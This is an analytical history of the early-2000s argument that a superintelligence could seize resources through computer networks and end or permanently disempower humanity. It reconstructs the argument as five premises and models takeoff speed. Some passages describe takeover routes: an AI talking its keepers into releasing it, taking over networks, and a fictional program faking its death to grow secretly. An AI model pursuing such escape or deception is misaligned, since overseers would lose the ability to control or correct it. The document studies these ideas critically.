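# Superintelligence acting through computer networks as a threat to human survival: the argument of the early 2000s and its later history

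## What superintelligence, existential risk and cyberspace meant around the year 2000

Between about 2000 and 2004, a few writers argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could gain control of the world's resources, starting with only a network connection, and that humanity might not survive. The main ones were Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Yale and later at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist in the United States. They feared that somebody would build such a machine with goals that conflicted with human goals, that it would gain resources through computer networks, that nobody would be able to stop it, and that people would then die or permanently lose control of their future. No single text of the period contains the whole argument. The writers took much of their vocabulary from older work on machine intelligence and nanotechnology, and they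 had in mind the Internet of their own day.

### Superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area. Bostrom counted social skills among these areas, along with wisdom and creativity in science. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) sets a slightly higher bar, requiring an intellect that "vastly outperforms" the best human brains across the same range. Social skills matter for what follows because a machine that was only a brilliant scientist would still depend on people to act for it, while one with superior social skills could also persuade them to.

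Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excluded Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It was good at only one game, and he did not think it was vastly better than the best humans even at that. He also excluded companies and the scientific community. Both achieve things that no individual could, but he thought they were too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and they do many things worse than a single person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Excluding companies matters to the argument because people have lived alongside powerful ones for centuries, so if a company counted as a superintelligence, there would be nothing new to fear.

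For Bostrom, a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a group of networked computers or even cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Only its performance counted, so it didn't matter whether the machine "really" thought or felt. In 1998 he made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

### Existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). An endurable disaster is one its victims can recover from or learn to live with. A terminal one kills them, or cripples them so badly and permanently that they can no longer live the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom gives examples for five of the six cells in the grid. The sixth, for disasters that are both global and terminal, is existential risk, the subject of the paper.

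| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He calls a disaster endurable, however horrible, if humanity could eventually recover from it. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would therefore be endurable. An all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been terminal for humanity. In his view, a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be, although it could be terminal for the cities it hit.

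The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive. Bostrom's list of existential disasters includes one where human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and greater abilities. A reader who sees no loss in staying human might not call that a disaster, so the definition reflects some of Bostrom's values.

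It also uses the word "risk" broadly, for any disaster that has some probability on the knowledge available at the time. Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk at the time because the physicists didn't yet know enough to rule it out. Calling superintelligence an existential risk in this sense therefore leaves open how probable the disaster is. Bostrom considered such risks special because nobody can handle them by trial and error, since there may be no chance to learn from the first error.

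### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

The idea that machines might improve themselves beyond human reach was some forty years old by then. Its best-known statement was *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

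The argument depends heavily on the word "unquestionably". A machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how much better the new machine will be, or whether the next step will be harder than the last. Later writers built growth models to address these questions. Still, the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credited Good with setting out the basic argument.

Good himself was hopeful. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would do so within the twentieth century. But he had seen the other possibility too. A timeline of early ideas about AI risk, lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, reprints a passage from 1959 in which Good wrote that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important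 thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. (lukeprog was the username of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute.)

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge took these up in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He used "singularity" for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence arrives and the old models of the world stop working, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, people might merge closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, biologists might find ways to improve the human brain, or large computer networks, together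 with their users, might "wake up".

Vinge took this last possibility seriously. He thought that the worldwide Internet, as a combined tool of humans and machines, was developing faster than any other project he listed and might bring on the Singularity first. His support for this was thin. He cited the help that system administrators got from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, and an analogy with the biosphere as a giant data processor, but he described no mechanism by which a network would become a mind. In the argument of the following decade, the mind already exists and uses the network to get hold of computers, money and people.

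Vinge's case against confinement proved more durable. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines behind rules or physical barriers and using only results that people had examined. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. (At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner are about five minutes for the masters.) The example rests on speed alone, and Vinge doubted that speed was the whole of intelligence, since a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand years might never reach a single human insight. He thought it more important to consider a qualitatively better mind, which he called "strong superhumanity",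 though this was much harder to picture. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible consequence, and perhaps not the scariest, given how people treat animals.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The early writers also assumed that a superintelligence would quickly develop molecular nanotechnology, which nobody had built. Also called molecular manufacturing, it is the proposed ability to build things atom by atom, including machines that copy themselves. Drexler made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he calculated how fast such machines could multiply. If each replicator takes 1,000 seconds to make another, one replicator becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings, as long as the raw materials last. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes robots the size of bacteria that feed on dirt or other organic matter and could eat up the biosphere.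 He put their deliberate misuse by people first in his rough ranking of ways for intelligent life to go extinct.

Molecular manufacturing matters to the argument about AI because it would turn intelligence into physical power. Bostrom expected the mature technology to yield very powerful computers, self-reproducing space probes and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. A machine that could design all this would not have to wait for human industry to develop it. Scientists already disputed these expectations. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the laws of chemistry rule out Drexler's self-copying assemblers, and in 2004 Britain's Royal Society judged self-replicating machines too distant to concern regulators.

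### Cyberspace and the networks of 2000 to 2003

The novelist William Gibson used the word "cyberspace" in a 1982 story, according to the SF Dictionary. In his novel *Neuromancer* (1984), it is a landscape of data that people enter by linking their brains to computers. The popular meaning moved away from this virtual reality as interest in the Internet grew rapidly, according to World Wide Words, a website about the English language. In February 2003, the US government published a *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, which used the word to mean the "interconnected computers, servers, routers, switches, and fiber optic cables" that allow a country's infrastructure to work, including banking, energy, telecommunications, transport, water and emergency services. The government called cyberspace the nervous system of this infrastructure and the control system of the country.

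That is a metaphor in a document written to justify protective measures. It is not evidence of how many power stations or water pumps an outsider could actually have commanded over the public Internet, and an argument about machine takeover depends on that number.

Networks also offered computing power. In 1998 Bostrom described a project that aimed to get 10 trillion operations per second from the Internet by having a hundred thousand volunteers install a screen saver that would do small pieces of a large computation. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 could perform 1.5 trillion per second. Bostrom also wondered whether a huge brain simulation might one day run across the Internet in this way, but he left the idea out of his estimates.

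Researchers could measure how fast software spread without anyone's permission. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, reported that the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of machines infected by Slammer, released on 25 January 2003, at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. At that pace, one infected machine would become more than 65,000 in a little over two minutes. In practice, Slammer slowed down because it overloaded the networks it used to spread. It still infected over 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

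Slammer spread faster than Code Red because it fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes, which an infected machine could send to random addresses as fast as its line allowed. Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for an answer. Slammer used a flaw in Microsoft database software for which a patch had been available for about six months. It carried no destructive instructions, and its traffic alone did the damage. Airlines cancelled flights, and *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reported that part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did data-entry terminals at the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. Many sites began to block the worm within an hour, but it had infected nearly every machine it could long before then.

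Slammer therefore spread faster than any human defender could respond, although it had no intelligence and its author had bungled its random-number generator. This is good evidence that a program can spread quickly through networks, but weaker evidence that it can take control of them, because Slammer exploited one known flaw and jammed the machines it reached without putting them to any use. Moore and colleagues pointed out that a more sophisticated worm could have stopped scanning once it had spread and lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines, ready to do harm later. Thomas J. Ryan had already imagined a more capable program of this kind in his novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), which lukeprog lists among the forerunners. The program learns to make itself more intelligent, gathers resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret.

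### The circle in which the argument arose

The people who connected these ideas mostly knew one another. Many of them were transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Bostrom had joined the movement in the 1990s, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes it as fractious and quasi-utopian. Much of the discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991. According to lukeprog, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public ideas that had circulated there. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit, with the Internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom cited Yudkowsky's work on the institute's website and thanked Brian Atkins, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher John Leslie and the nanotechnology researcher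 Robert Freitas for comments. He had presented an earlier version of the paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded to promote nanotechnology. These people read each other's drafts and argued on the same lists, so their agreement about superintelligence or nanotechnology is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

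## The argument as its authors stated it, 2000 to 2004

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned readers outside this circle in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in the April 2000 issue of the magazine Wired. He wrote that his worry began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil say that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always thought of such robots as science fiction. He now expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and he was very uncomfortable that his own work might help to build the technology that replaced humanity.

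Joy's main fear was self-replication. A bomb blows up once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine can copy itself and get out of control. Building these would require knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities, so Joy thought small groups, or even individuals, would be able to cause mass destruction.

Joy relied on two other writers for his discussion of intelligent machines. One was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil had quoted in a book. Kaczynski imagined people letting machines make more and more decisions, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". The other was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries competing with each other for matter, energy and space to drive prices beyond what humans could pay. Neither writer described machines setting out to seize power, and Kaczynski wrote explicitly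 that he was not suggesting this. Joy gave his readers reasons to fear replacement by machines in general, but he did not describe a single machine that pursues its own goal and that people try and fail to stop.

### A single machine with the wrong goals

That machine is at the centre of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design document written for the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky wanted to show how to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, and he discussed the danger mainly as background. In the scenario he treated as the default, a "seed AI" (a program designed to improve itself) becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology as fast as the physical steps allow. It would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

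Yudkowsky had two reasons for assuming such a powerful machine. The first was engineering caution. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue is conservative if he assumes half the expected traffic, but the bridge's engineer is conservative if she assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Likewise, an AI designer should plan for a takeoff that lasts weeks or hours and for a machine that has its own nanotechnology. This is a sensible way to choose a safety margin, but it isn't evidence of what will happen. The second reason was that Yudkowsky thought this scenario was the most likely one. To support that, he referred readers largely to another of his papers, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.

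He gave much more attention to the machine's goals. He argued that human beings resent exploitation and overthrow chiefs because their ancestors lived in tribes where politics decided who got food and mates. Such a complicated instinct would not appear in software by accident, so he called the idea of an AI rebellion absurd. An AI might still try to exterminate humanity, but it would not make speeches declaring that humanity's time was over. He worried about programmers making mistakes, and argued that a flawed AI might also become very powerful. An AI could begin a fast takeoff once it had enough computing power and enough skill at rewriting its own code, however badly it had been taught to care about people.

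Bostrom discussed the same danger in one paragraph of his 2002 paper on existential risks. He divided these risks into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach posthumanity. In a "shriek", a posthuman world arises but realizes only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable, and in a "whimper" it gradually loses the things we value. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth of the eleven bangs, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Bostrom listed the bangs roughly from most to least probable, but offered the order as a starting point for discussion rather than a firm claim.

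Bostrom wrote that the makers of the first superintelligence might by mistake give it a goal whose pursuit would wipe out humanity, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He thus assumed the step from intelligence to power, which many readers would find the hardest to accept. He came closer to arguing for that step when he discussed uploads, human minds copied into computers. He wrote that an upload that kept improving itself might gain power to match its intelligence, because it could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology. He did not repeat the point for artificial intelligence, though the same reasoning easily applies.

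Bostrom also lists flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, describing in one sentence a machine that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. In a related shriek, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and uses it to take over the world, which then reflects the group's values. This scenario involves no programming error.

In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that he thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate us in a conventional war. He called the idea common in the mass media, and Kevin Warwick had defended it in *March of the Machines* (1997). Bostrom's own scenario therefore depends on a machine far above the human level. Elsewhere in the paper he warned that people overrate dangers that make a good story, such as an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes repel, and underrate sudden extinction, which makes a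 poor one. An ingenious machine that escapes from its laboratory also makes a good story, so the same warning applies to it.

A year later Bostrom gave reasons for what he had assumed. He thought the first superintelligence would plausibly be very powerful, because it would plan better than people and could develop technologies including advanced weapons. He wrote that it would "quite possibly" have no rival, and that it could kill all other agents, block their attempts to interfere or persuade them to change their behavior. Even on an isolated computer that could only exchange text with its handlers, it might talk them into releasing it. As "preliminary experimental evidence" for this last claim, he cited a web page about role-playing tests in which Yudkowsky played the machine.

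Planning, technology and persuasion are real candidates for the missing step, but Bostrom only listed them, in a paper he described as a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. He did not explain how a machine would get from its first plan to its first weapon. Besides a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories, he described a second kind of bad outcome, a "false utopia", which is a world that we might now judge desirable but in which people have irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

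Bostrom's 2002 paragraph refers readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis of the programming mistake, and the finished version cites Bostrom's ranking to show how serious the danger is.

### The books by Rees and Posner

Two established scholars from outside the circle soon published books on threats to humanity. Bostrom (2009) counted both books among the three serious recent ones on existential risk. The third was *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction* (1996) by the philosopher John Leslie.

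Martin Rees, Britain's astronomer royal, published *Our Final Century?* in May 2003. In an article two weeks earlier, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) feared engineered viruses and, more generally, a world in which ordinary citizens have the destructive power that only the leaders of nuclear superpowers once had. He had in mind a human loner with "the mindset of those who design computer viruses". Like Joy, he worried about individuals with dangerous knowledge, and the article does not mention a superintelligence.

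Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, discussed the danger from AI in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, published by MIRI (the later name of the Singularity Institute), reprints his main passages. Posner thought that robots with more than human intelligence might exist some day, perhaps within decades, and that they might have as little regard for us as we have for chimpanzees. He thought they might turn on their creators unless people programmed them carefully.

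According to MIRI, Posner apparently knew none of the earlier work except Kurzweil's, so his agreement counts for more than agreement within the circle. It is not fully independent, since Bostrom had read Kurzweil too. Posner's reason for fear was also different. He imagined robots that become aware of themselves, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species". Yudkowsky had dismissed a very similar idea of rebellion three years before.

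### Which texts name computer networks

Of these writers, only Yudkowsky clearly named a computer network as the way a machine would gain power, and he did so in two passing remarks. The first is in a humorous list of film clichés about AI. He mocked most of them but called a few "fairly realistic", including the newborn AI that takes over the entire global computer network in five minutes. His one-line explanation was that people are bad at network security because networks are not their native environment.

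The second remark comes in a passage about slowing down an AI that is close to takeoff. He wrote that an unfriendly AI smarter than humans is "probably" a total loss for humanity even if it sits in a basement with no Internet access and only a text terminal, and "definitely" one if it is loose on the Internet. On this view, access to the network makes an already probable disaster certain.

Neither remark explains how control of computers becomes control of the physical world. In a different chapter, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI able to work out how proteins fold could develop nanotechnology with the help of commercial laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order. He did not explain how the AI would get an Internet connection, pay for the order, or find a person to open the package.

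In the other texts, networks have different roles or none:

- Joy, who had worked on computer networking for 25 years, thought that runaway copying in a network could at worst disable a machine or bring down the network. He contrasted this with the physical damage that self-copying robots or organisms could do.
- In 2002 Bostrom mentioned the Internet as a place where people might find designs for dangerous nanomachines.
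- In 2003 Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might run on networked computers, but the machine in his escape story is cut off from every network and gets out by conversation.
- Rees described an interconnected world that is vulnerable to "cyber" threats, but the threats come from people.
- The passages by Posner that MIRI reprints are about robots.
- Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, an article on the theme of his book, put global warming, nuclear war and "grey goo" (runaway nanomachines) in the foreground. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, included "computers replacing humans entirely" in a list of threats, and added that some people would welcome it. He did not mention networks there.

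The claim that a superintelligence could take over the world from a network connection is Yudkowsky's, and he gave no argument for it. A complete argument requires combining it with Bostrom's points about planning, technology and persuasion.

### The argument in five premises

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence. Bostrom saw no good reason to treat this as a negligible possibility within the lifetime of people then alive. Yudkowsky was trying to build one. Joy thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and Posner that robots might surpass people within decades.
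2. The machine's goals conflict with human goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky blamed mistakes by programmers. Bostrom added selfish owners, and Posner added robots that change their minds.
3. The machine gains resources through computer networks. This is Yudkowsky's claim.
4. Nobody can stop the machine. Bostrom assumed this in 2002 and called it quite possible in 2003. Yudkowsky inferred it from the speed at which a machine could improve itself.
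5. If a machine has goals that conflict with ours and nobody can stop it, then it kills all human beings or permanently takes control of their future from them. Bostrom described endings of both kinds.

Therefore humanity dies out or loses control of its future for good.

The conclusion follows as long as all the premises are about the same machine. If one superintelligence has bad goals but stays under control, and another escapes but has good goals, then each premise except the last is true of some machine, but no disaster follows.

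The fifth premise is that if the machine's goals conflict with ours and nobody can stop it, disaster follows. The second premise is that the goals do conflict, and the fourth is that nobody can stop the machine, so these three premises together imply the disaster. The machine's capability and reach are reasons to believe the fourth premise and are not used directly in this last step.

The argument can therefore hold without networks. A machine that persuades its keepers to release it, or one that people depend on too heavily to switch off, as in Kaczynski's story, also satisfies the fourth premise, so perfect computer security would close only one route to power. The first premise is also stronger than the argument needs. A machine that was superhuman at planning, invention and persuasion could be just as hard to stop even if it had no talent for music. There may be a limit to how far this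 requirement can be lowered, since Bostrom, in his footnote on robot wars, did not believe that robots about as clever as people could exterminate humanity.

The second premise also requires less than many readers suppose. The machine need not hate anyone, and its goals need not conflict with those of its builders, since the owners in Bostrom's repressive regime get exactly what they want. One such machine among many would be enough if the others failed to stop it. But the premise still requires some conflict of goals, because otherwise there is no harm, and some inability to resist, because otherwise people can repair the harm.

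The argument needs different versions of the fourth and fifth premises for extinction than for permanent loss of control. For extinction, the machine's goals must lead it to actions that leave no survivors, but it has to be unstoppable only until everyone is dead. It could release a self-copying weapon, break down the next day, and still cause extinction. For permanent loss of control, the goals can be much milder, as in the false utopia, but the machine must be able to defeat every later attempt to remove it, including attempts that use other machines. Showing that no system could hold power for centuries therefore answers only the argument for permanent loss of control.

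People could also lose control without suffering a disaster. Yudkowsky hoped that a Friendly AI would become what he called a Sysop, a superintelligence that runs all the matter in human space like an operating system and makes it impossible to harm people without their permission. Nobody could overrule it. He thought this acceptable because a machine could have absolute physical power without behaving like a dictator. Bostrom also mentioned a friendly superintelligence as one form that a beneficial world order under a single agency might take. The conclusion describes an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense only if people lose most of their potential along with their control, so the second premise has to establish that they would.

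The argument has one more logical gap, because the early writers mostly claimed that each step might happen, and steps that are each possible are not always possible together. Perhaps anyone skilled enough to build a superintelligence would also be skilled enough to give it good goals. Yudkowsky argued in reply that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI but not to understand how to build a Friendly one. In 2001 he believed that building an AI at all took more skill than making it Friendly. He expected this to reverse as computers improved, and thought that with enough computing power an ordinary good programmer might build an AI. If he was right that computing power can replace understanding in building an AI but not in making it Friendly, the first two premises fit together well, and fit better as computers improve.

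### Objections in print before 2005

Joy's essay reported two objections to Kurzweil's prediction that people would become robots or merge with them. One came from the philosopher John Searle, who told Kurzweil that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. The five premises do not require machines to be conscious, since a machine that felt nothing could still make and carry out plans. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether it is conscious, and Posner wrote that a robot's destructiveness does not depend on consciousness.

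The computer designer Danny Hillis told Joy that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. His point also bears on the fourth premise, since slow change gives people time to notice a problem and respond. It is weaker against Kaczynski's story, in which the change is also gradual and people lose control of the machines by getting used to them.

The chemists George Whitesides and Smalley, the critic of Drexler's assemblers, argued against grey goo in separate articles in Scientific American in September 2001. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers recommended both articles in *The End of the World*, an undated reading list on Joy's theme. He considered the threat from AI and nanotechnology real but was optimistic that solutions and countervailing forces existed. If the chemists were right, Joy lost his most frightening example, Bostrom lost the danger at the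 top of his list, and those who warned about AI lost their favorite explanation of how it could turn intelligence into physical power. Yudkowsky had written a few months earlier that such means were probably unnecessary, because more than human intelligence is "enormous power" in itself. That is too quick, because an opponent who rejects nanotechnology can fairly ask what the machine would use instead.

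Yudkowsky objected to Joy's remedy, which was for humanity to give up the most dangerous technologies. He replied that saying "we" must relinquish them assumes a unity that humanity does not have. If the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computers would go on improving, and AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then smaller groups, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that supporters of relinquishment try it first on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. His objection is consistent with the danger Joy described. If anything, it supports the first premise, because it implies that somebody will build the machine whatever most governments decide.

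The objection Yudkowsky heard most often, which concerned the second premise, was that one of an AI's subgoals, such as curiosity, might become more interesting to it than Friendliness and take over. He answered that a subgoal, in the design he proposed, is only a prediction that some action will serve the main goal. If the prediction fails, the subgoal loses its value, and an AI that understood its own code would treat a subgoal that took over as a bug. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a subgoal also becomes the main goal, but through the programmers' mistake. Yudkowsky's answer holds only for a machine built with one explicit main goal and with everything else derived from it.

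## How a machine could surpass human intelligence, and how fast

The first premise of the argument is that somebody builds a superintelligence. Bostrom defended it by arguing that machines would reach roughly human ability and soon afterwards go far beyond it. His case that they would reach human ability relied mainly on an estimate of how much computing a brain does.

### How much computing a brain does

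In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) estimated the processing power of a human brain at between 100 million and 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). A good personal computer of the time ran at about a thousand MIPS, and the fastest supercomputer at about 10 million.

The two ends of the range come from different methods, which Bostrom had explained in 1998. For the upper end, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷. For the lower end, the roboticist Moravec worked out how much computing a machine needs to do the job of the human retina and scaled the result up to the whole brain. His answer is a thousand times smaller because a program can often do the work of many neurons without imitating each one. Finer imitation would take more computing power; Bostrom noted in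 2005 that simulating a whole brain in the detail planned for the Swiss Blue Brain project would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

Computers were improving so quickly that a thousandfold uncertainty changed the forecast by at most twenty years. Under Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. Bostrom expected the best supercomputer to reach the upper figure before 2019. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by October 2005, and the American machine Summit passed the upper one in 2018.

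Bostrom forecast the hardware well, but software was the harder problem. He argued that it must have a solution, since human brains already have one, and he described two ways to copy it. Neuroscientists might learn the brain's basic principles well enough to program them, or nanomachines might take a frozen brain apart and record every connection. Companies instead built the AI systems of 2026 by training very large neural networks with backpropagation, which traces an error back through the network and adjusts each connection accordingly. Bostrom knew the method in 1998 but thought it worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, because it "doesn't scale well". This mistake only slightly weakens his conclusion, because he had left room for methods nobody had thought of yet.

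### Fourteen years or a few days

For the second step, Bostrom made a short calculation in 2000. If computers keep doubling in speed every two years, their speed doubles seven times in the fourteen years after machines reach human level. The machines would then think 2⁷ = 128 times as fast as people (Bostrom wrote "more than a hundred times") and do a year's worth of human thinking in under three days. He had earlier described a mind with human abilities but much higher speed as a "weak superintelligence". In this calculation, the whole speedup comes from the chip industry's faster hardware rather than from machines improving themselves.

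Three years later Bostrom wrote that the last stage, from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence, might take "days rather than years", because getting from the computers of 2003 to human level looked much harder than getting from human level to superintelligence. He did not derive a length of time from this comparison of difficulty. For fourteen years to shrink to a few days, the machines would have to do the research themselves and do it faster as they improved. Bostrom thought this possible, but in 2000 he had warned that improvements might get harder to find once researchers had made the easy ones. He saw "no clear way of predicting which way it will go".

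### The feedback as an equation

A simple equation shows what the disagreement is about:

dI/dt = c Iᵖ

Here I is the machine's intelligence, set to 1 at human level, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. The constant c sets that speed at the start. The exponent p determines how much each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. When I doubles, progress becomes 2ᵖ times as fast, or about 1.4 times if p is 0.5, two times if p is 1 and four times if p is 2.

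The figures below use c = 0.35 per year, so that p = 1 reproduces Bostrom's doubling every two years.

| p | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 1 to 128 | The last doubling, from 64 to 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 years | 60 years | 19 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 14 years | 2 years |
| 1.1 | 1.9 years | 11 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 8 days |

The first doubling takes about as long in every row, so the cases would be hard to tell apart at that stage. After that, each doubling takes longer than the one before if p = 0.5, though intelligence never stops rising. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and intelligence in the equation becomes infinite after 2.9 years. No real machine could have infinite intelligence, so some physical limit must make the equation fail before then.

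In the row for p = 1.1, growth is technically explosive but hardly faster than Moore's law for the first decade, so 1 should not be treated as the border between safety and disaster. A takeoff lasting days requires a p well above 1 or a much larger c. If c were 365 times as large, steady doubling would reach 128 in fourteen days.

### Chalmers and Yudkowsky on the returns

Chalmers gave a careful philosophical version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished AI (human-level), AI+ (more intelligent than any person) and AI++ (superintelligence). He argued that people would build AI, which would lead to AI+ and then to AI++, unless something such as a catastrophe or a decision to stop prevented it. He allowed that building human-level AI could take centuries.

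Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ depends on his proportionality thesis. In the version quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After fifty generations, the result is 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if each gain is only half the previous one (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), no machine is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. The thesis is thus a claim about returns on research. It does not specify how long each generation takes to build. If every generation takes equally long, growth is exponential (p = 1). Growth is faster than exponential only if more intelligent machines also finish their successors sooner.

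Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns as an open problem. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example distinguishes the return on each round of investment from the time a round takes, which are easy to confuse, though Yudkowsky did not offer it as evidence about minds. A round is short for a machine that can improve its own code in an hour and long for one that needs a new chip factory.

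He then described three possible worlds:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", useful results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gets back 6.908 units (using natural logarithms). If it adds those to its effort it gets 6.915, and after another round still 6.915 to three decimal places.
- In the "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up a world economy that was already growing exponentially, perhaps until it doubles every month to every year. No single machine contributes more than a sliver of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate about takeoff.
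- In the "intelligence explosion", an AI gets large returns from better software and more computers before it has to wait for new factories.

Yudkowsky defended the third, mainly with evidence from human evolution. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to evolve into *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* took to evolve into *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become dramatically harder to evolve. He also pointed out that human inventors have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could.

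He himself called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It gives some indication of how hard the steps were, and so is some evidence against the fizzle, in which improvements quickly become almost impossible to find. It is much weaker evidence for the explosion, because early humans did not design their successors' brains, and evolution's history therefore shows very little about how much faster a more intelligent designer would take those steps.

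### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputed the claim that self-improving machines will get more intelligent at an accelerating rate for long enough to far surpass human intelligence. He considered this an extraordinary claim that needs equally strong evidence, and he gave several reasons to expect the growth to slow down: good ideas become harder to find, single bottlenecks can hold up a whole field, physical resources run out, and huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest improvements in performance.

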